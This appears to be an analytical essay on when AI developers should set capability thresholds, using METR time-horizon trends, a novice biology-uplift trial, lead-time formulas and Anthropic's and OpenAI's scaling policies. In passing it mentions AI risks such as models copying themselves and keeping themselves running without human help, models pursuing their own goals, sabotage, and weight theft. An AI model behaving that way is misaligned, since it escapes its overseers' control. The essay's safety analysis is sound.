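Better tests can still leave a wide band, which weakens the objection that the band will shrink as this young science matures. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its intervals for recent models significantly narrower. The result it published for Opus 4.6 twenty-two days later still had an upper limit more than twelve times the lower one.

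Better statistical methods can also extract more information from the same test results. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Their method predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that sets its safety margin as a number of doublings in task length may therefore leave much less room in one part of the scale than in another.

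By November 2026, METR had made its task set harder by adding some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By then, more than six months had passed since METR's warning in May, long enough for time horizons to triple if they double every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

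The update also included tasks that require judgment, which models still clearly fail. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these can still show an upper limit on some abilities, but people have to grade them, so they are slow to run and their results are easier to dispute.

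Outside reviewers can add evidence that no standard test provides, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

The record of 2026 suggests that tests improve in jumps, and that models catch up within weeks or months of each jump. More testers and money could shorten the wait for better tests, which might make a fixed threshold fairly precise for cyberattacks, where a test can closely resemble the harm. For biological weapons, Anthropic already knew that its models could pass the quick tests. It needed to find out what a novice could do in a laboratory with a model's help, and a more accurate score on those tests would not have shown that.

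## Short model generations and the time that safeguards need

Even a company with a perfectly accurate test would have to decide how early to act, because models keep improving while it waits for the next round of tests and then builds its safeguards. How early it should act depends on how fast the models improve and how long those steps take.

### The pace of progress

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon slightly more than triples in a year at the older pace and grows tenfold at the newer one.

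Some of the difference comes from how progress is measured. METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from the two sets. The switch cut the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. The starting year also matters, because the same data give a doubling time of 89 days if the count starts in 2024. Using the older tasks, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated roughly 210 days for the long run, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025 up to August. All of these estimates show progress speeding up, but by different amounts.

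Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures of capability. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked which best predicted the later ones. On three measures, including METR's time horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much. This caveat is important for a threshold about biological weapons.

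New models also arrive every few months. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's o3 followed o1 by 120 days, GPT-5 followed o3 by 113, and GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5 by 126. GPT-5.1 came out between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but it scored only a quarter of a point more than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, too little to count as a new generation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is dated 5 February 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.2.

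Anthropic has moved at a similar speed. It released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and Cotra notes that the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. METR had measured Mythos Preview by 8 May 2026, about three months after Opus 4.6 was released. By 23 September it had tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. A generation at either company therefore seems to last between two and four months.

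### How long the tests take

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Companies also test individual models before release, which shortens the time between evaluations, but a model can exist for some time before the public hears of it. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, nearly seven weeks after METR made them.

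Writing new tests takes longer than running old ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' work. Ten specialists working full time would need eight weeks, during which the time horizon grows by about another 40 percent.

The most realistic tests are the slowest. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology. It did not name the trial, but it very probably meant the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They thank four people at Anthropic for helping to design and run the study.

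### The trial with novices

The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

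The participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together, they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

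The main outcome was how many participants completed all three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a separate group of experts and forecasters had expected 12 and 27 percent. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the cell task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the later four tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger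 share of the AI group had completed the step in 21 cases. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

The participants' habits probably limited how much the models helped. Karnofsky's imagined expert coached a novice by looking at photographs of the work, but 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image. The models also often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial was easier than real life in other respects, since nobody had to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

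The models changed during the study. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and participants could use it for about the last two weeks. Claude Opus 4.1 reached them on 18 August, four days before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published, on 18 February 2026, both developers had released at least two newer generations of models. The longest time horizon had risen from about two hours, for o3, to about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, which Anthropic gives as a main reason why its evidence on biological risk remained ambiguous.

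Laboratory work took only eight weeks of that delay. Analysis and writing took the other six months, and the companies involved may well have heard the results earlier. Publishing within a month would have made the result much more current, although GPT-5 would still have played only a small part in it.

A slow trial can eventually justify a safeguard, but it can hardly ever justify going without one, and a faster write-up would not change that. If a trial shows that a model is dangerously helpful, the finding stays useful because the model's stronger successors are presumably dangerous too. If it shows no danger, the finding covers only the models tested, which may be two generations old. Hong and colleagues themselves caution against using their numbers to estimate the worst case.

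### How long the safeguards take

Companies publish very little about how long their safeguards took to build. In the best documented case, Anthropic announced its first policy on 19 September 2023 and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards twenty months later, with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In that period the best time horizon doubled about five times, from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to about two hours for o3.

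Twenty months is a poor estimate of lead time, though. No threshold had been crossed, so nobody was working against a deadline, and Anthropic was inventing much of the method. A company starting today could copy some of it.

In the same case, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Epoch's list dates to 24 February 2025. Opus 4 followed 87 days later with the safeguards running. So a company can finish and switch on safeguards in under three months if its staff have already worked on them for a year or more. Rules about a company's own use of a model can be put in place even faster, as OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra showed.

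Security against the most capable states is at the other extreme, and nobody can say how many months it would take. Anthropic cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of protection for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

### The latest workable line

Suppose safeguards must be working by the time the frontier reaches a dangerous capability level, D. If they take L months to build, work must begin at least L months earlier. If the company tests its models every I months, a model could cross the threshold just after one round of tests and go undetected until the next, I months later. To leave enough time in this worst case, the threshold can be no higher than the level the frontier reaches L + I months before it reaches D.

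If capability doubles every d months, it doubles (L + I)/d times in that period. The true level at which the company needs its warning is D divided by 2 to that power. Dividing again by the safety margin m allows for error in the test. The latest workable line is then

T = D / (m × 2^((L + I)/d))

If today's best models are already above T, no new threshold can give the full warning.

It may be easier to think in months. Call today's frontier F. It will reach the dangerous level in d × log₂(D/F) months, and a usable line exists only if

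d × log₂(D/F) > L + I + d × log₂ m

The left side is the time remaining, and the right side is the time the company needs. The last term converts the safety margin into months.

A worked example needs a dangerous level, D, and there is no agreed figure. In May 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong proposed halting development once METR's 50 percent time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. That is about how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference will accept. The contributor admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary and cared more about having a concrete commitment. The table sets D at two working months, or about 333 hours, purely for illustration. It also assumes an evaluation interval of three months and puts today's frontier at 27 hours, the longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for public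 models on their newer, harder tasks.

| Doubling time | Lead time | Margin m | Latest workable line | When the frontier gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | none (1) | 18.5 hours | 2 months ago |
| 7 months | 12 months | none (1) | 75 hours | in 10 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | 3.4 | 22 hours | 2 months ago |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | none (1) | 59 hours | in 4 months |
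| 3.6 months | 6 months | 3.4 | 17 hours | 2 months ago |

At the current pace, the frontier will reach 333 hours in 13 months. A company that needs 12 months for safeguards and up to three to notice the crossing is already two months late. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have 25 months, which is enough if the test is accurate. But the top of METR's error bar for Mythos Preview is 3.4 times its estimate, and allowing for that margin would use up a year, leaving less than the 15 months the company may need.

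Halving the lead time puts the line ahead of the frontier again, but only if there is no margin. More frequent testing also helps. With a 12-month lead time and almost no interval between tests, the first line in the table would move from 18.5 hours to 33, and the frontier would still be about a month from reaching it.

The two-month proposal included a more hopeful estimate of roughly two years to prepare, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months. That estimate is too long if two months means working time, or about 333 hours. METR's highest estimate in May was at least 16 hours, and going from 16 hours to 333 takes fewer than four and a half doublings, or about 15 months. The most likely explanation is that the proposal used two calendar months, including nights and weekends. That comes to about 1,460 hours, which models would reach after 23 months. However, METR counts only the hours a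 person spends on the task.

The author has another, stronger reason for optimism. Safeguards take time to build, but a company can halt in a day, so the threshold for halting needs almost no lead time and can be close to the dangerous level. That leaves all the time before the threshold for preparation. The author wanted people to use that time to work out which protections would be good enough at the dangerous level, because OpenAI's framework does not define them.

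### How much depends on the assumptions

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. With a lead time of 12 months and no margin, METR's January estimate of 131 days puts the line at about 30 hours, just ahead of the frontier. METR's estimate of 89 days, which starts the count in 2024, puts it at under 10 hours, too low to be usable. Both estimates come from the same table and cover overlapping groups of models. Even within the 95 percent interval around the 131-day figure, 107 to 161 days, the line ranges from 17 to 47 hours.

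Forecasts for a single year can also be wrong. Within about two months, Cotra raised her time horizon forecast for the end of 2026 from about 24 hours to more than 100 hours, and in November METR reported 27 hours. Her forecasts and METR's result are only loosely comparable because METR had made its tasks harder in the meantime.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but capability rises in jumps as new models are released. Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon should have grown by a factor of 1.6 over that period, but it grew by a factor of about 2.4. To keep its full lead time even after a jump that large, a company has to divide its threshold by another 2.4. This lowers the 59 hours in the table to about 25, just below today's frontier.

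Much larger jumps are possible in principle, but there is little evidence of them so far. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that developers would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, mainly by training models far more heavily through trial and error. They didn't reach it. GPT-5 and its rivals were better than the older trend predicted, but not by a large margin.

A steady increase in speed would be harder to notice than a jump and could do as much damage. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and argues that the effect could compound as AI takes over more of the research. That estimate is uncertain, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be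 surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the doubling time in the example fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 halfway through the 15 months a company needs, the frontier would double about six times in that period instead of the planned four. To leave enough time, the threshold should have been about 4.4 hours, which Opus 4.5 passed in November 2025.

Progress could also slow down, for instance if companies can no longer afford to multiply the computing they use for training. If a company had set its line at 18.5 hours and the doubling time then went back to seven months, it would have 29 months to prepare safeguards that take 15, so they would be ready more than a year early. Overestimating the pace is therefore a less serious mistake than underestimating it, and doubt about the pace, like doubt about the test, is a reason to set the line lower.

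A more basic objection is that time horizons may be the wrong scale. Naam found that horizons in OpenAI's internal work were far shorter than public tests imply, and that they grew far more slowly between June and October than the public trend would predict. If a danger depends on messy work of that kind, it may still be years away. But then the dangerous level must also be set using horizons on messy work, and nobody has proposed such a figure.

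The uneven part of the scale that Nguyen and Fithian found, between 2 and 30 minutes, matters less here because every threshold discussed is above it. In that higher range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. No one knows whether that holds up to 333 hours, since METR has few tasks close to that length.

For biological weapons, the problem is worse than an uneven scale. The models in the laboratory trial already outscored experts on several biology tests, yet they made no clear difference to how many novices finished. Estimating a doubling time for the help that novices get would require running the same trial on at least two generations of models, and Hong and colleagues have supplied only the first measurement. Until there is a second, anyone who applies the formula to biology is using the pace of progress in software.

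Nobody knows the dangerous capability level, D, and the latest workable threshold is proportional to it. Confusing calendar hours with working hours would put D off by about a factor of four. That would move the threshold by the same factor, or about seven months at the current pace.

### Building before the line fires

A company can start work on safeguards before a model crosses the threshold, so the lead time in the formula covers only the work that remains at that point. If Anthropic's 87 days are typical of a company that has prepared, the lead time drops to about three months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and tests every three months, the latest workable line rises to 105 hours, which the frontier would reach in about seven months. With the margin of 3.4, the line is at 31 hours, which is still ahead of the frontier, but only by about three weeks.

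For misuse filters, this reply seems right, and it describes what Anthropic did. Its threshold served mainly as a deadline.

Companies still have to decide when to begin work on safeguards. If a company needs a year of preparation followed by three months of finishing, the most important date is the start of that year, and a threshold reached at the end of the year comes too late to set it. The company has to rely on a forecast or use a lower capability threshold as the signal to start. Such forecasts have been off by months, even when made by people who study the subject full time. A rule that makes developers wait between models would help in a different way, by lengthening the doubling time itself.

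A company also has to know which safeguards to prepare, and Anthropic found this hard for models several generations away. When a generation lasted a year or more, a company had years to work this out. At two to four months each, three generations can pass in less than a year, so a company may have to start building safeguards before it can specify them.

Security against the most capable states is the hardest case. RAND considers it impossible today, so two years may be an optimistic estimate for achieving it. If it did take two years, the threshold for a danger that arises at 333 hours could be no higher than about 1.8 hours at the current pace of progress. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that level in April 2025, two months before the trial with novices began.

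## Whether drawing the line early is a real cost

There is no technical barrier to setting a threshold as low as 1.8 hours. A company with that threshold would have had to act in April 2025 on a model that seemed harmless to nearly everyone. Under the argument against fixed thresholds, this is a failure. But if acting early is only a nuisance, companies can set their thresholds low and put up with the false alarms.

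### What an early threshold can damage

Karnofsky has made the fullest case that acting early does harm. He thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible relative to the burden it puts on the business. If a rule is very burdensome but adds little safety, staff look for ways around it, and outsiders may turn against safety rules in general.

A company that chooses its safeguards years in advance may work hard on the wrong one. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's effort to limit how fast data could leave its systems was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

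A company can also undermine the purpose of its rules by following them exactly. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and that the delay had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The change was probably sensible, but at the current pace of progress, three more months between tests lower the latest workable line by a factor of 1.8.

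The same revision removed a threshold that Anthropic had come to consider too early. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have needed the ASL-3 safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

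Karnofsky also felt pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds that would have forced a pause. Anthropic behaved differently when less was at stake. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it wanted. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A company can easily be cautious about a doubtful case when that only means writing a document, but it is harder when that means pausing for a year.

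### How many false alarms to accept

The case for acting early rests on the difference between the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and that safeguards will come too late unless the company acts now. Let *L* be the cost of being late, meaning the extra loss if the danger is real and the company has not acted. Let *E* be the cost of being early, meaning the loss if the company acts and there was no danger. The company should act when

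*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *E*

which is the same as acting when *p* is greater than *E* / (*E* + *L*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless three-month halt would cost $5 billion and halting too late would cost $500 billion. A company should then halt once the probability of danger passes 5/505, or about 1 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, continuing has an expected cost of $25 billion, while halting has an expected cost of $4.75 billion. The company should accept up to 100 needless halts for each one that is needed.

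Companies rarely state such a ratio. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that none specified how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how to estimate that risk. They want companies to publish both, along with how many false alarms they would tolerate to avoid a miss. All three researchers work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster unless developers change course, but they wrote the paper in their own names.

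Collman and colleagues consider the frameworks overconfident. A test shows the least a model can do, but companies often treat the result as the most. OpenAI's framework at the time let the company investigate and overrule an alarming result, but gave it no way to discover that a reassuring one was wrong. They argue that a company in that position should make very conservative decisions.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required a sixfold buffer between the models the company had tested and the point where they might become dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic candidly admitted that some of its tests were not designed to establish that buffer, and it dropped the figure because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. But the company still has to weigh missed dangers against false alarms every time it clears a model, and without a figure, outsiders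 can't see how it does so.

The rule is less helpful when the feared loss is human extinction. The loss *L* is then so large that almost any believable probability justifies a halt, and the exact threshold hardly matters. Collman and colleagues largely accept this, since they think an honest estimate would already show that the risk is unacceptable. People who disagree with them mostly disagree about the probability *p*, and a decision rule can't resolve that disagreement.

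### A filter, a delay and a halt

The cost of being early depends heavily on what the company has to do when a model reaches the threshold. The table keeps the cost of being late at $500 billion and changes only the response. The costs are again invented, and the comparison favors the filter because it assumes that a filter would prevent as much harm as a halt.

| Response | Cost if needless | Probability of danger that justifies it |
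|---|---|---|
| Switching on a filter | $50 million | 0.01% |
| Halting for three months | $5 billion | 1% |
| Halting for three years | $100 billion | 17% |

If a test result suggests a 2 percent chance of danger, the company should have switched on the filter long ago. A three-month halt is justified at that point, but a three-year halt is much too early. The same capability threshold can therefore be too late for one safeguard and too early for another.

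Companies' actions roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without proof of danger and later described their cost to the company as reasonable. Withholding a finished model costs more because the company loses sales, though it can still use the model for its own research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was holding back an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, its best at the time, without broadly slowing its development work. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to prevent the model from misbehaving inside the company or someone from stealing its weights.

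A company can also plan ahead to make a halt cheaper. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. Collman and colleagues point out that a later version left this promise out, and that none of the other four frameworks had anything like it. A halt will be ruinous for a company that has promised investors and customers a new model every few months, but that is a result of the company's own choices.

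### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has dropped the most expensive commitment of this kind. Until February 2026, its policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptably low. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that pledge and moved the more demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards that were already in place.

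Anthropic reasoned that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, it argued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence other developers.

The old pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

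Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, keeps a smaller pledge about models that could automate AI research. The company promises to delay such a model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. In effect, the pledge covers the cases in which a pause would hurt the company least. Neither promise applies to a close race with at least one careless competitor, which seems the most likely situation, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

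GovAI's reaction was negative at first but became more favourable on a closer look. GovAI still worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic could probably report that the risk is too high and defend the release without causing one. GovAI also fears that other companies will weaken their commitments and use Anthropic as an excuse.

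However, GovAI had never thought a pause was likely. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would have fallen behind by honouring it or, if it used the exception, been tempted to argue that its models added little to the risk even if they added a lot. GovAI preferred that the company drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks, although Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was much harsher. He agreed that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, and that hardly anyone wanted it to pause merely because it had said it would. But employees had described the pledge to outsiders as binding, and people had relied on it when deciding whether to support the company or work there. He thinks the broken promise will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He also expects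 weaker safeguards now that no one at Anthropic has to fear a forced stop.

Karnofsky has observed that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz uses this against him too, arguing that if Karnofsky is right, a company that gives up its promise to pause also makes a law requiring pauses less likely.

Much of this damage came about because Anthropic tied the threshold to a response it was never likely to carry out. The pledge put pressure on the company's assessors while it lasted, and outsiders relied on protection they did not have. A more modest promise would have given the public less protection on paper, but it might have lasted longer and protected them at least as well in practice.

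### Crying wolf

Karnofsky also worries that if a company pauses and cannot show why, fewer people may listen when better evidence arrives. He expects officials to find the company deluded, and its competitors to raise money and hire more easily.

This objection applies to a halt meant to persuade governments or competitors, but hardly to filters, which a company can switch on without persuading anybody. Even a halt that works may look like a false alarm, since people who see no disaster can conclude there was never any danger, and in the zone of ambiguity nobody can prove them wrong.

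In February 2026, Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, partly because of its threshold for cyberattacks. On 30 November, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic had put off the first phase of training its next model until at least January. The delay was at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up.

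Contrary to what one would expect from the crying-wolf objection, OpenAI joined the call for guardrails, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

This is encouraging, but it is a mild test. Share prices move for many reasons, and six weeks is a short time. The political climate had also changed since February, and by then the White House had signed an accord on AI safety with the leading companies. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost to itself, but six weeks with a rising share price hardly meets that condition.

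Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sent a mixed message. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An audience that hears this much reassurance may take the warning less seriously, even if it has never heard a false alarm.

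Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky about what an early pause would communicate. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. The two have different audiences in mind, and an American official may see a costly pause without proof as foolish, while a foreign government may find it convincing because it is costly. Nobody has yet tried a pause long enough to test these reactions.

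### The threshold or the competitors

In the earlier example, a company that saw a 5 percent chance of danger was right to halt for three months. Now suppose that its competitors carry on and one soon builds an equally dangerous model, so that halting prevents only a tenth of the loss. The cost of being late falls from $500 billion to $50 billion, and the probability that justifies a halt rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. The company should now carry on, although its model, test results and capability threshold have not changed.

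Stopping too early also does a company more harm if it stops alone, and fast progress makes this worse. At the current pace, competitors' time horizons grow by about 30 percent during a six-week delay and about a thousandfold in three years. If the doubling time were seven months, they would grow about 35-fold in three years. A company that stopped could copy some of what its competitors learned, so it would not fall that far behind, but it could hardly expect to lead again.

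How much harm a company can prevent alone depends on the danger and on how far ahead of competitors the company is. If competitors' models give equally good advice on making weapons, withholding one model achieves little. If the company is well ahead, no one else has a model as dangerous, so halting prevents most of the harm while the lead lasts. In June, The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that slowing down alone could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going. If it did, no probability of danger would justify halting alone. This argument suits a company that wants to keep building, but it could still be right.

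Some downsides of acting early would remain even if every developer had to stop at the same threshold. Patients would still wait longer for any medicines that AI helps discover. Companies could still work on the wrong safeguards, and a shared rule would spread that mistake across the industry. The mistake would probably also be harder to correct, because few legislatures work as fast as Anthropic, which amended its own policy four times between April and July 2026.

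These are nearly all the drawbacks of a filter, and they are small. Most of the harm from a long halt comes from acting alone, which loses the developer its lead and creates much of the pressure on assessors. Karnofsky doubts that companies could solve this by agreement, because some developers close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. That counts against voluntary promises, but a law would bind those developers too. If every developer had to halt, the company in the example would again be right to stop at a 5 percent chance of danger, even if a needless halt did five times as much harm.

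## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations so far assume that crossing a threshold does not change the pace of progress. That is reasonable for weapons, since a model that can help a novice make a virus does not speed up the development of the next model. Because a model that can do AI research does speed it up, some developers have a research-acceleration threshold, which is crossed when AI speeds up AI research by a stated factor.

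A company that reaches this threshold has less time to prepare all its other safeguards. If AI has just doubled the pace of progress, models will improve as much during 12 months of work on safeguards as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, or in three years if the pace doubles again after six months.

AI research might not keep speeding up, because experiments need computing power, which AI cannot increase at will, and the easy ideas run out. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

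### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing and in the efficiency of algorithms.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, had a single test for the threshold. A model met it if the company determined that the model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

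Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Either of two developments would meet the July threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI. That rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

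The February test covered only what one model could do, but the July version also covers the overall pace of progress. The baseline no longer refers to particular years. If progress without AI was unusually fast for three generations, the company has to double that faster rate.

The July revision also settled a dispute about what counts as acceleration. Suppose a company's progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it steady. AI would then be doubling the pace, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the earlier trend might just continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway improvement, but the company would still owe half its progress to AI, and its pace could jump once whatever was slowing it went away. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

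Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling the output of researchers. In Anthropic's example, computing triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one.

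Cotra extends this reasoning to the researchers' work. She estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Experiments also need computing, and if labour and computing matter equally, the speed of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the speed-up needed now at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it comes from a very simple model.

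This makes the earliest signs of acceleration hard to use. A company can count code every day, and Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, Cotra thinks output would have to far more than double for progress to double.

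### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement can also be met in two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a superhuman research agent. The second, a lagging indicator, is that models improve by a whole generation in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keep up that pace for several months.

OpenAI adopted this wording in April 2025, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still treated that framework as current in July 2026. In May 2026, the LessWrong contributor who proposed a halt at a two-month time horizon argued that both indicators come too late. On this argument, the indicator based on a superhuman research agent is met only when the model can already do AI research better than the best people. With the lagging indicator, about three years' worth of progress would go by before OpenAI had to act.

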